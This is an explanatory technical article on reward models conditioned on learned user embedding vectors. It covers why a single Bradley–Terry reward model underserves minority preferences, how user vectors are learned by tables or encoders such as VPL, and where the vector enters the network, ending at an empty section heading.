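# Reward models conditioned on learned user embedding vectors

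## Why one reward model fails people who disagree

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, so that preferred responses score higher, and then use the scores to train or steer a language model. An ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the response. A reward model conditioned on user vectors also receives a list of numbers that represents one person and is learned from that person's choices. All users share the network, but the same response can score high with one person's vector and low with another's. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version for language models, called P-RLHF (personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback).

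Developers add a user embedding as an input because the way they train an ordinary reward model makes it handle disagreement between people poorly.

### From comparisons to a reward

Reward models are trained on preference comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses and marks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says pairs are popular because they are simple and fit probabilistic models of choice. It also warns against treating the labels as ground truth. People make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and an annotator may favor an answer that is longer, or one that is confident but wrong.

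To turn choices into numbers, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero means that the person is equally likely to pick either response, and a gap of 2.2 means that they pick $y_1$ about 90% of the time. Because the probabilities depend only on gaps, adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself.

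Training adjusts the network until the choices in the data become as probable as possible. With $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss to minimize is

$$L = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

The network is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top. The layer turns the last hidden state (the vector the model computes at the end of the text) into a single number.

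Developers use the reward in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model to increase its average reward, minus a penalty, scaled by a parameter $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses and keep the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward network. It still defines an implicit reward, calculated from how far the model's probability for a response has moved from its starting value. With any of these methods, a ranking that is wrong for some users affects how the model behaves for them.

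### One score for a divided group

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the person who made the choice. It therefore assumes that $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,u) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ for every user $u$, which Li and colleagues call preference uniformity. They consider this assumption reasonable for qualities such as factuality and safety, where the aim is to learn the preferences users share, but undesirable for others, such as style.

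Real annotators often break the assumption. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had been published only with aggregated labels. They found diverging preferences in about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, each judged by four annotators, and in 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, each judged by three to five. Both counts leave out pairs on which every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference. When the researchers read samples of the contested pairs, they found that verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors such as hallucinated content played a part in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore does not look like carelessness, though the share involving errors is not small. A user vector can only help with disagreement that persists,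 and a split vote on one pair does not prove that tastes are stable, since the same person may judge the pair differently next week.

Li and colleagues prove two lemmas about what a single reward model does with such data. For the first, suppose that $n$ people label the same pair and $k$ of them prefer $y_1$. Write $s$ for the gap in reward. The loss on this pair is

$$-k \log \sigma(s) - (n-k)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)$$

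and its derivative with respect to $s$ is $n\sigma(s) - k$. That is zero exactly where $\sigma(s) = k/n$. The fitted probability is the vote share.

The second lemma compares the two groups' errors. Let a majority group make up a fraction $w$ of the users and prefer $y_1$ with probability $p_1$, while the remaining users prefer it with probability $p_2$. The pooled probability is $w p_1 + (1-w) p_2$. This differs from the majority's probability by $(1-w)|p_1 - p_2|$ and from the minority's by $w|p_1 - p_2|$. The minority's error is larger, and it grows as the majority grows.

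Suppose 70% of users prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, and the other 30% prefer A with probability 0.2. The pooled probability of preferring A is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

| | Share of users | True probability of preferring A | Fitted probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Minority | 30% | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

A single model must rank the two responses the same way for everyone, and here it puts A first. Its pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher, is 90% for the majority but 20% for the minority, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Over all users, its accuracy is 69%, the highest any single ranking of these two responses can reach. A model given each user's group would put B first for the minority and reach 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87%.

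Li and colleagues describe the first lemma as an equivalence to majority voting, which is slightly too strong. The fitted reward still reflects the size of the majority, since a 69% majority produces a smaller reward gap than a 99% majority. The minority's preference disappears when the reward is optimized. Best-of-N sampling picks A over B every time. In RLHF, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by $e^{s/\beta}$, where the reward gap $s$ is about 0.8 here. With $\beta = 1$ and even starting odds, the language model would produce A 69% of the time, in line with the vote. With $\beta = 0.1$, a more typical value, the odds become about 3,000 to 1.

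### How far the lemmas reach

The first lemma assumes a reward function that can take any value on any text, and it is informative only where several people have labelled the same pair. Much preference data has one label per pair, so the vote share is 0 or 1 and the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows toward infinity. In a real network the gap stays finite because the network must fit thousands of similar texts at once, which the lemma does not cover.

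A single reward model can also fail when the same response appears in several pairs. Suppose three users rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these proportions, because each one requires a positive difference in reward, but the three differences (A minus B, B minus C and C minus A) must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles, along with differences between annotators, among the standard violations of the Bradley–Terry assumption.

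*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a theorem that covers this more general case. It treats the annotator's identity as one kind of "hidden context", meaning anything that influences the labels but is not an input to the model. When comparisons cover all pairs of alternatives evenly, the fitted rewards order the alternatives by Borda count, which is the average probability that an alternative beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and, again, an unrestricted function, but the result holds even when no scores can match the vote shares.

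Borda count ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms the students who need the money. For example, if 80% of users mildly prefer an answer without the grant (probability 0.7) and 20% almost never do (0.01), the pooled probability is 0.56 and the answer without the grant wins. Averaging the two groups' reward gaps, weighted by group size, would instead favor the answer that mentions the grant by 0.24.

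Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on every individual label, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on pairs held out from training. If the models reproduced vote shares, they would give the winning response a probability near 1 on pairs where nobody dissented, and at most about three quarters on contested MultiPref pairs. On MultiPref, the averages were 0.669 for agreed pairs and 0.663 for contested ones, so the models were about equally confident on both. On HelpSteer2 the averages were 0.718 and 0.678, a small gap in the expected direction. These results do not refute the lemma, which is about pairs in the training data, but its reassuring implication, that a moderate score signals a split vote, did not hold for new text.

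The second lemma needs smaller corrections. Li and colleagues state it with a strict inequality for a majority at least as large as the minority. The inequality is strict only when the groups differ in both size and preference, because the two errors are equal at 50/50 and both are zero if the groups have the same preference. The proof also covers only two groups. With three, the smallest group can be the best served. For example, if 45% of users prefer A with probability 0.9, 35% with probability 0.2 and 20% with probability 0.5, the pooled value is 0.575, which misses the smallest group by 0.075 and the largest by 0.325. Users are poorly served when their preference is far from the pooled value, which can happen even in the largest group.

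Li and colleagues also ran the two-group case as an experiment. They took comparisons of Reddit post summaries from the ten annotators with the most labels and replaced the labels so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. They then trained one ordinary DPO model on all the comparisons. Its implicit reward agreed with the majority's labels 74.8% of the time and with the minority's 25.1%. These figures add up to almost 100%, which suggests that the model ranked the longer summary first in about three quarters of cases for both groups. An ideal fit would have ranked it first every time and scored 100% with the majority and 0% with the minority. The trained model was less extreme, but its agreement with the minority was still far below chance.

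### Adding the person as an input

One option is to have the model predict the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response, and Zhang and colleagues built a variant that predicts a mean and a variance. On MultiPref, the variant was better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.615, where 0.5 is chance, against 0.438 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same individual labels. But it predicted individual annotators' choices with 66.4% accuracy, about the same as the 66.3% for a plain Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes. Predicting that people will disagree about a response helps flag it, but does not show which side a given user will take. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) attributes this gap to what it calls persistent annotator identity. A person's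 tastes run through all their choices, and a model that averages over people separately for each response cannot use that consistency.

Anonymous labels may not show how preferences differ between people. If everyone in a population preferred A with probability 0.69, single labels on that pair would look the same as those from the 70/30 population above. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix of annotator types. A user identifier on each label helps because it links one person's choices across many pairs.

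The conditioned reward model puts that identifier to work. Each user $u$ has a vector $e_u$, and the reward becomes $r(x, y, e_u)$. The Bradley–Terry model stays as it was, except that it now applies to one person at a time:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,e_u) - r(x,y_2,e_u)\big)$$

The loss is the same sum as before, but each comparison is scored using the vector of the person who made it. In the 70/30 example, two different vectors can give a reward gap of 2.20 for the majority and −1.39 for the minority, whereas the single model gives everyone a gap of 0.80. The vector may be stored in a table or computed by a second network from a few of the user's choices, and a person with no labels gets a generic vector. Most users will have labelled only a tiny fraction of the pairs the model has to score, so the method assumes that a short list of numbers can capture how people's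 tastes vary, and that what the network learns from some users applies to others.

Instead of learning a vector for each user, a developer can put a written description of the user into the prompt. The description covers only what someone thought to write down, whereas a vector can pick up tastes that show only in the user's choices. Another alternative is to give each user separate network weights. This allows for larger differences between people but requires training and storing more parameters per person, with very little data to train them on. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) calls a separate model for each annotator expensive and often impractical, and mentions a dataset with more than 8,000 annotators.

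Learned annotator embeddings were used in text classifiers before reward models, because annotators also disagree about labels for hate speech or humour. Kocoń and colleagues trained such embeddings in 2021. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave each annotator a trainable vector inside a shared classifier, and added a second vector computed from the annotator's labels on other texts. They report gains of 4% to 17% across four datasets with more than 50 annotators each, for less than 1% more parameters. They also tried the simpler method of pasting the annotator's ID into the text as a string, and found that it made the predictions worse.

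## How a user's vector is learned

A user's vector comes from either a lookup table or an encoder. Developers train the lookup table together with the reward network. The encoder is a second network that reads a few of the user's labelled comparisons and outputs the vector.

### A table with one row per user

A lookup table is a matrix of trainable numbers with one row for each user. Li and colleagues built one for P-RLHF from the workers' original labels on the Reddit summaries. They numbered the ten most active workers from 1 to 10 and used the number 0 for everyone else. A training step then goes as follows:

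1. Pick a comparison and look up the row of the worker who made it.
2. Give the row to the network along with the prompt and each of the two responses, which produces two rewards.
3. Compute the usual Bradley–Terry loss from the gap between them.
4. Adjust both the row and the network's weights slightly so that the loss falls.

A user's vector affects the loss only on that user's comparisons, so only that user's labels change it. Everyone's labels change the network's weights, because the weights affect the loss on every comparison.

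The effect of one label is easiest to see when the reward is simply the inner product of the user's row $e_u$ and the hidden state $h(x,y)$ of the text. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the row like this, where $s$ is the current gap between the two rewards:

$$e_u \leftarrow e_u + \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\big(h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big)$$

The update moves the user's row in the direction of the preferred response's hidden state minus the rejected one's, and the move is smaller if the model already predicted the choice. Suppose the row starts at (0, 0), the hidden states are (0.2, 0.9) for the preferred response and (0.8, 0.7) for the rejected one, and $\eta$ is 1. The row becomes (−0.3, 0.1), and the predicted probability of the user's actual choice rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If the first number tracked length, the model would now score shorter answers slightly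 higher for this user.

Learning a user's row takes many such steps. The ten workers in Li and colleagues' study supplied 23,292 training comparisons, an average of more than 2,000 each. Most users will never label nearly that many, which is a reason to reduce how much must be learned from each user's labels.

Li and colleagues describe three designs, which make different assumptions about how one person's tastes relate to another's. In the uniform design everyone has the same vector, and the result is an ordinary reward model. In the individual design each user has a separate vector, stored as an offset from a generic one. In the cluster design the model has $K$ shared vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$, and each user has only $K$ weights:

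$$e_u = w_{u,1}v_1 + w_{u,2}v_2 + \dots + w_{u,K}v_K$$

Li and colleagues write this as $V \cdot w_u$, where the matrix $V$ holds the shared vectors and $w_u$ holds the user's weights. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the user belongs to one of $K$ clusters. Any other weights give a blend of the shared vectors. Their experiments use $K = 5$, so a worker's own labels are needed to estimate only five numbers instead of thousands, while everyone's labels train the shared vectors. But if no blend of the five vectors expresses a person's taste, more labels from that person alone will help little. Li and colleagues did not tune $K$ much, so their experiments give little evidence about how many vectors a population needs.

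*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) applies the same idea to the reward itself. A frozen language model embeds each response, the columns of $V$ are $K$ candidate reward directions in that embedding space, and users differ only in their weights. When the reward is an inner product, this is equivalent to the cluster design, because blending the vectors gives the same number as blending the $K$ rewards: $(\sum_k w_{u,k} v_k)\cdot h = \sum_k w_{u,k}(v_k \cdot h)$. The equality generally fails if the vector passes through the layers of a language model, as it does in P-RLHF's experiments. A blended vector can then produce a reward that is not a weighted average of the $K$ separate rewards.

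### Computing the vector with an encoder

A model can also learn a general rule for turning a user's labels into a vector, instead of storing a vector for each user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, VPL, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

VPL starts from a small set of comparisons labelled by one user, usually eight in the language experiments. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a vector. A small network, the pair encoder, takes the vectors of the preferred and the rejected response and outputs one vector for the comparison. A self-attention layer then combines the comparison vectors using weighted averages whose weights depend on the vectors themselves. The influence of one comparison can therefore depend on the others, and the number of comparisons can vary.

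The encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each coordinate, which define a Gaussian distribution over possible user vectors. The variance is meant to represent the uncertainty that remains about the user after seeing their labels. If someone has only labelled pairs on which everybody agrees, those labels don't distinguish them from other users, so a good encoder would return a wide distribution. VPL draws a vector $z$ from the distribution and joins it to the language model's vector for a new response. Another small network turns the two into a reward.

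Ideally, training would maximize the probability of each label averaged over every possible $z$, but nobody can compute that average exactly for a neural network. VPL maximizes a substitute, where $C_u$ is the set of comparisons that goes into the encoder, $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p$ is a fixed or learned prior, usually close to a standard Gaussian:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C_u)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z)-r(x,y^-,z)\big)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

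With $\beta = 1$, this is a lower bound on the ideal objective. Its first term is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood averaged over draws of $z$, which is higher when the encoder produces vectors that help predict the user's choices. The program draws random noise $\varepsilon$ and sets $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ so that the gradient of the prediction error can pass back through $z$ and update the encoder.

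The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty that measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For a standard Gaussian prior, it is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$ per coordinate, which is zero only if $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, when the labels have had no effect on that coordinate. The penalty discourages the encoder from narrowing its distribution when doing so doesn't improve predictions. It also keeps users' vectors close enough to the prior that a vector drawn from the prior still gives a sensible reward.

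The penalty can easily outweigh the gain in log-likelihood from knowing the user. A single coordinate with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ adds 2.3 to the penalty, while on a pair that splits users evenly, perfect knowledge of the user improves the log-likelihood by only 0.69. At $\beta = 1$, the objective may be best met by an encoder that returns the prior for everyone, a failure known as posterior collapse. Poddar and colleagues used a much lower $\beta$ in their language experiments: 0.0001 on Pets, a synthetic dataset about favorite animals, and 0 on UltraFeedback-P, where each simulated user judges responses by a single quality such as helpfulness or honesty. With $\beta$ at zero, nothing in the objective rewards a wide distribution, and the noise in $z$ usually makes predictions worse. VPL's UltraFeedback-P results therefore support using an encoder, but give little evidence that having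 it output a distribution helps.

Training also has to stop the encoder from depending on one particular set of labels. Poddar and colleagues made 4 or 8 copies of each training comparison and paired each copy with a different random sample of the same user's other labels. The choice to predict stays the same while the evidence about the user changes, so the encoder has to extract what the samples have in common. The samples came from a pool of 100 labelled comparisons per user for GPT-2 and 16 for the larger language model, Llama-2-7B. Even a pool of 16 allows 12,870 different sets of eight. Poddar and colleagues found this augmentation essential as they moved to larger datasets with more users.

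*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduces VRF, a later method whose encoder computes a separate Gaussian from each comparison and multiplies these Gaussians together. The mean of the product is an average that gives more weight to more certain comparisons. For instance, a comparison that points to +1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and one that points to −1 with a standard deviation of 1 combine to 0.6. VRF then measures the distance between the resulting distribution and each of $K$ shared distributions, and converts these distances into weights on $K$ reward functions. It therefore uses both an encoder and the blending idea from the cluster design. Replacing the multiplication with a plain average lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points on three datasets.

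A weakness of multiplying Gaussians is that every added comparison shrinks the combined variance, even if it contradicts the others. Lee and colleagues show a user with varied tastes who gets a higher uncertainty than one with narrower tastes and the same number of comparisons, but that difference has to come from the variances of the individual comparisons, since the formula ignores conflicts between them. VPL's self-attention could in principle detect such conflicts. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) handles weak evidence at a later stage, with a reward network that increases the influence of $z$ when the user's labels give a clear signal and reduces it when they don't.

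### What a new person has to provide

A lookup table has no row for a user who joins after training. The generic vector can stand in, but it doesn't personalize the rewards. To personalize them, developers must collect labels from the new user and train a row, normally with the shared network frozen so that nobody else's rewards change. An encoder also needs labels from the new user, but no further training. It computes the vector from a few labeled comparisons and can run again if the user adds more.

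Lee and colleagues timed both approaches. Three methods that fit a new user's weights by gradient descent took 83 to 114 milliseconds per user, while VPL took 0.2 milliseconds and VRF took 0.6. These times exclude the language model's pass over the labelled texts. For a million users, the total is about 32 hours at 114 milliseconds each and 10 minutes at 0.6. A tenth of a second is not a problem for one user, so the difference matters mainly to a company that updates all its users at once.

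Accuracy is a better reason to care about the choice, but the evidence on it is mixed. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users, the accuracy of PReF, a gradient-based method, fell from 94.4% on users in the training data to 81.1% on new users when tastes were most diverse. LoRe, another gradient-based method, lost less than a percentage point, so fitting weights to a new user doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy much. An encoder doesn't guarantee a useful vector either. In the same study, VPL, which uses an encoder, predicted the choices of new, real annotators less accurately than a model with no user input.

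In its own UltraFeedback-P tests, VPL needed two to eight labels from each user, but those labels were unusually informative because Poddar and colleagues had removed every pair on which all the simulated users agreed. Similarly, in Pets, where the two kinds of user disagree only about cats and dogs, the encoder received only comparisons of cats with dogs. Poddar and colleagues compare this setup to a fixed survey from which each new user answers a few questions, and they name the reliance on such a survey as a limitation. Labels that people leave during ordinary use will often concern pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, so VPL will need more of them to learn as much about each person.

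### Choosing which comparisons to ask about

The Pets example shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Four kinds of animal make six possible matchups, and only cats against dogs tells the two kinds of user apart. A developer who chose that matchup would need only one question. If the developer picked matchups at random, the chance of never asking about cats and dogs would be 48% after four questions and 23% after eight.

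VPL chooses which comparisons to show new users by their expected information gain, which is how much the answers would narrow the distribution of $z$ on average. The program samples many candidate sets of two to eight comparisons. For each set, it runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers (4 patterns for two comparisons, 256 for eight), and it keeps the set with the largest gain. To simplify the calculation, it treats all patterns as equally likely. The search runs once, after training, so every new user gets the same comparisons regardless of their earlier answers.

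Poddar and colleagues report that choosing which queries to ask gives the same performance with half as many queries in simulated control tasks, where a robot or a point in a maze has to infer which goal its user prefers. An appendix reports a larger reduction, from about eight random queries to about two chosen ones. Neither result is likely to carry over to real people. One reliable answer can distinguish two types of user, and four can distinguish ten, but real tastes don't fall into a small number of types and real answers contain mistakes. The method also relies on the encoder's variance being meaningful, which is doubtful in a model trained with $\beta = 0$, as VPL was on UltraFeedback-P.

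Developers can choose informative questions without an encoder too. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) treats a user's reward as a weighted sum of known features and looks for an efficient way to estimate the weights from choices. For a choice between two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and the information that one comparison provides about the weights is

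$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of the choice and $\Delta$ is the difference between the options' features. A comparison is most useful when the model can't predict the answer and the options differ in a respect that earlier questions haven't covered. The same calculation would work for a new user's weights in the cluster design if the reward is an inner product.

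### Updating vectors as feedback arrives

The methods so far learn from a fixed set of labels, but a deployed assistant gets feedback gradually and on only some of its responses. *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a table of user vectors and continues to train it under these conditions. Unlike an ordinary reward model, COPE learns from a written comment and a score instead of a choice between two responses, and it uses a single language model both to write responses and to predict how the user will score them. When predicting scores, the language model acts as a reward model conditioned on a user vector.

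After each round of interactions, COPE makes one combined update from three objectives, which train different parts:

| Objective | Source of the signal | User's vector | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the user's written comment more probable | Comment | Trained | Frozen |
| Predict the user's score | Score | Trained | Trained |
| Write better responses | Score, or the model's own prediction if there is none | Frozen | Trained |

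A user's vector changes only in rounds when that user gives feedback. In the other rounds, the predicted score still helps train the shared model.

Cao and colleagues tested COPE on 256 simulated users with 51 training interactions each. The users commented on a quarter, half or three quarters of the responses, so in the sparsest setting each vector was learned from about 13 comments. Another language model played the users and scored the final responses out of 10. When users commented on half the responses, the untrained assistant scored 2.36 and COPE scored 4.69. Most of this gain doesn't depend on user vectors, because a version that used a written summary of each user instead scored 4.47. That version also lacked the objective based on comments, without which COPE scored 4.57, so using a vector instead of a summary added about 0.1 points. Adding retrieved examples of the user's past interactions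 raised COPE's score to 5.23, which suggests that the vectors lacked some of the information in those interactions.

The choice of what to freeze mattered more. The score fell from 4.69 to 4.18 when the comments also trained the shared model, and to 4.45 when the third objective also trained the vectors. Cao and colleagues attribute the second drop to overfitting, since the third objective adds no new information about the user.

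They also checked whether the predicted scores could rank two responses to the same request. Of 423 pairs where the simulated user preferred one response, the model ranked 207 correctly and 78 incorrectly, and gave both responses the same score in the other 138. Cao and colleagues report 73% accuracy, which excludes the ties. Counting each tie as half right gives 65%.

To simulate a change of taste, Cao and colleagues replaced every user with a different one partway through training but kept the old vectors. When the new users asked about the same range of subjects, the personalization score dipped slightly and soon recovered. It fell further before recovering when the subjects were also new. The shared model kept training throughout, which may explain part of the recovery.

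## Where the vector enters the network

To score a text, a reward model looks up a vector for each token, passes these vectors through the layers of a language model, and computes a numerical reward from the last hidden state. A user's vector can enter at any of these stages. The entry point determines which differences between users the model can represent, and how much computation it takes to score the same text for many people.

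### Why adding the vector isn't enough

The simplest way to include the user is to give each text a shared score $g$ and add a number $b$ that depends only on the user:

$$r(x,y,e_u) = g(x,y) + b(e_u)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the user's number appears in both of them:

$$r(x,y_1,e_u) - r(x,y_2,e_u) = g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2)$$

If the user vector only adds a number to the reward, that number cancels when two responses are compared, so every user gets the same predictions. Training can't fix this, because the loss doesn't depend on $e_u$. The gradient with respect to $e_u$ is therefore zero, and the user's row in a lookup table stays at its starting values. The number still cancels if it also depends on the prompt, since both responses answer the same prompt. It would be useful if users gave ratings, because it could capture how some people rate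 everything higher than others do, but that habit can't be seen in comparisons.

One natural design, which appends the user's vector $e_u$ to the last hidden state $h(x,y)$ and applies the usual linear layer, has this flaw. The layer outputs $w_h \cdot h(x,y) + w_e \cdot e_u$, so the user's part is again just an added number. Fine-tuning the language model doesn't help, because the model computes $h(x,y)$ before the user's vector is appended.

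For example, let $f$ be +1 for a long response and −1 for a short one, and $e$ be +1 for a user who likes long responses and −1 for a user who likes short ones. If the reward is the product $f \times e$, the long response's reward minus the short one's is 2 for the first user and −2 for the second, so the model predicts that they pick the long response with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, respectively. A linear layer on $f$ and $e$ computes $af + be + c$, which makes the difference $2a$ for both users. If each user supplies half the comparisons, the best fit sets $a$ to zero and predicts a probability of 0.5 for both.

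Two ReLU units are enough to solve the problem. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The reward $\mathrm{relu}(f+e) + \mathrm{relu}(-f-e) - 1$ matches the product in all four cases:

| Response | User likes | relu(f + e) | relu(−f − e) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Short | Long | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Long | Short | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Short | Short | 0 | 2 | 1 |

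The network has to combine the user's vector with the content of the response, either by multiplying them or by passing both through a nonlinear layer.

### Using the vector as the final layer

If the reward is the inner product $e_u \cdot h(x,y)$, the user's vector replaces the final linear layer that an ordinary reward model applies for everyone. Each number in the vector sets how much one feature of the text counts for this user. Li and colleagues describe this option but leave testing it to future work.

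The inner product lets users weight the features in the hidden state however they like, but it can't create new features. Suppose that a user's ideal response has length $m$ and that their reward for a response of length $f$ is $-(f-m)^2$. If the hidden state contains only $f$, no vector can express this taste, since every choice of weight means either "longer is better" or "shorter is better". Expanding the square shows what the hidden state would need:

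$$-(f-m)^2 = -f^2 + 2mf - m^2$$

The last term depends only on the user, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The remaining terms are the inner product of the user's vector $(1, 2m)$ and the text's features $(-f^2, f)$. For a user whose ideal length is 2, responses of length 1, 2 and 3 get rewards of 3, 4 and 3. The inner product can therefore represent an ideal length, provided the shared network has learned to encode the squared length in the hidden state.

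Rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each text and a column for each user. An inner product with $d$ numbers per user can produce only tables of rank $d$ or less, in which every column is a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns. It could reproduce any table if $d$ equaled the number of users, but developers want short vectors that they can learn from few labels.

Reversing the sign of a user's vector reverses all of that user's preferences. So if all users prefer accurate answers, their vectors must have something in common, which is one reason to build each vector as a generic vector plus a personal offset.

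### Concatenation and a multilayer network

VPL concatenates the encoder's vector $z$ with the response's embedding $h$ and passes the result to a multilayer network. Each unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot h + v \cdot z + c$, so $z$ only shifts the value of $w \cdot h$ at which the unit switches on. Personalization comes from the nonlinearity that follows, as in the example with two ReLU units.

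This makes the network flexible. With enough units, it could represent the taste for an ideal length using one number per user, even if the hidden state contained only $f$ and not its square. But it has to build the interaction between user and response from many units that switch on or off, and two responses sometimes activate the same units. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, $z$ then contributes equally to both rewards, and its contribution cancels when they are subtracted. A small change in $z$ doesn't affect the prediction, so the encoder gets no gradient from that comparison. With an inner product, the gradient vanishes only if the two hidden states are the same or the model already predicts the choice with near certainty.

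Poddar and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, to fine-tune the language model that embeds the responses. They found that, unlike in typical RLHF, they had to train for at least one full pass over the data to fit the encoder and the reward network.

The extra input seems to do little harm when users all judge by the same standard. Poddar and colleagues trained on a version of their UltraFeedback data in which every simulated user judged responses by honesty. VPL predicted 77.16% of choices correctly, and an ordinary reward model predicted 77.04%.

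### Scaling and shifting the response's features

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents SPL, a successor to VPL that uses the user's vector to modify the embedding of the response. One map turns $z$ into a list of scales $a(z)$, another turns it into a list of shifts $b(z)$, and the network applies them to the embedding one coordinate at a time:

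$$h' = a(z) \odot h(x,y) + b(z)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other. If an embedding is (0.2, 0.9), the scales are (2, 0.5) and the shifts are (0.1, 0), the result is (0.5, 0.45). The user's vector has increased the first feature and reduced the second. The technique, called feature-wise modulation or FiLM, comes from a 2018 network for answering questions about images.

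What modulation adds depends on the layers after it. If a single linear layer with weights $w$ follows, the reward is

$$r = \big(w \odot a(z)\big)\cdot h(x,y) + w \cdot b(z)$$

If only a linear layer follows, the shift depends only on the user and cancels when two responses are compared. This leaves the inner product of the hidden state and the user's personal weights, $w \odot a(z)$. Because a map produces these weights from $z$, $z$ can be shorter than the hidden state, which is not possible when the user's vector is itself the final layer. If nonlinear layers follow, the shift also matters because it can change which units switch on, as in VPL.

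In SPL, unclear labels are meant to reduce the influence of $z$, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The layer receives a sampled $z$ but not the variance that measures the encoder's uncertainty, so it has to learn from the data which values of $z$ should have less influence.

The layer adds little training time. SPL also changes the encoder and the training loss, and all these changes together lengthened training by 0.6% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.7% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

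### Placing the vector before the text

In P-RLHF's experiments, Li and colleagues put the user vector at the start of the language model's input, before the text's token vectors. It serves as a soft prompt, a trainable vector in a position where a word's vector would normally be. They used one vector per worker, though the design allows several. The language model processes the whole sequence, and a linear layer shared by all users turns the last hidden state into the reward.

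A shared linear layer is enough here because the user's vector has already interacted with the text. Each attention layer adds information from earlier positions to each token's representation, with weights that depend on the token. The user's vector occupies one of those positions. A vector for someone who dislikes jargon could therefore strongly affect how the model processes technical terms but barely affect how it processes other words. Later layers transform the result further, so the final hidden state depends jointly on the user and the text.

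A soft prompt also lets the model use the user's vector as it processes the text, so it can extract the features that matter to that user. When the vector enters after the language model, the model has to summarize the response without information about the user, and its last hidden state has to keep everything that any user might care about. If someone dislikes answers that end with a question, but the hidden state contains no record of how the answer ended, no later multiplication or multilayer network can recover that information. Fine-tuning on everyone's labels tends to make the model keep features that matter to many users, but a rare preference contributes little to the loss.

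A single vector may not be able to redirect a large network this precisely. It can influence the reward only through attention patterns and transformations that all users share, and we can't tell from the architecture alone which tastes the trained model will be able to express. The inner product is more limited, but it is easier to work out which tastes it can express.

### One pass per text or one pass per user

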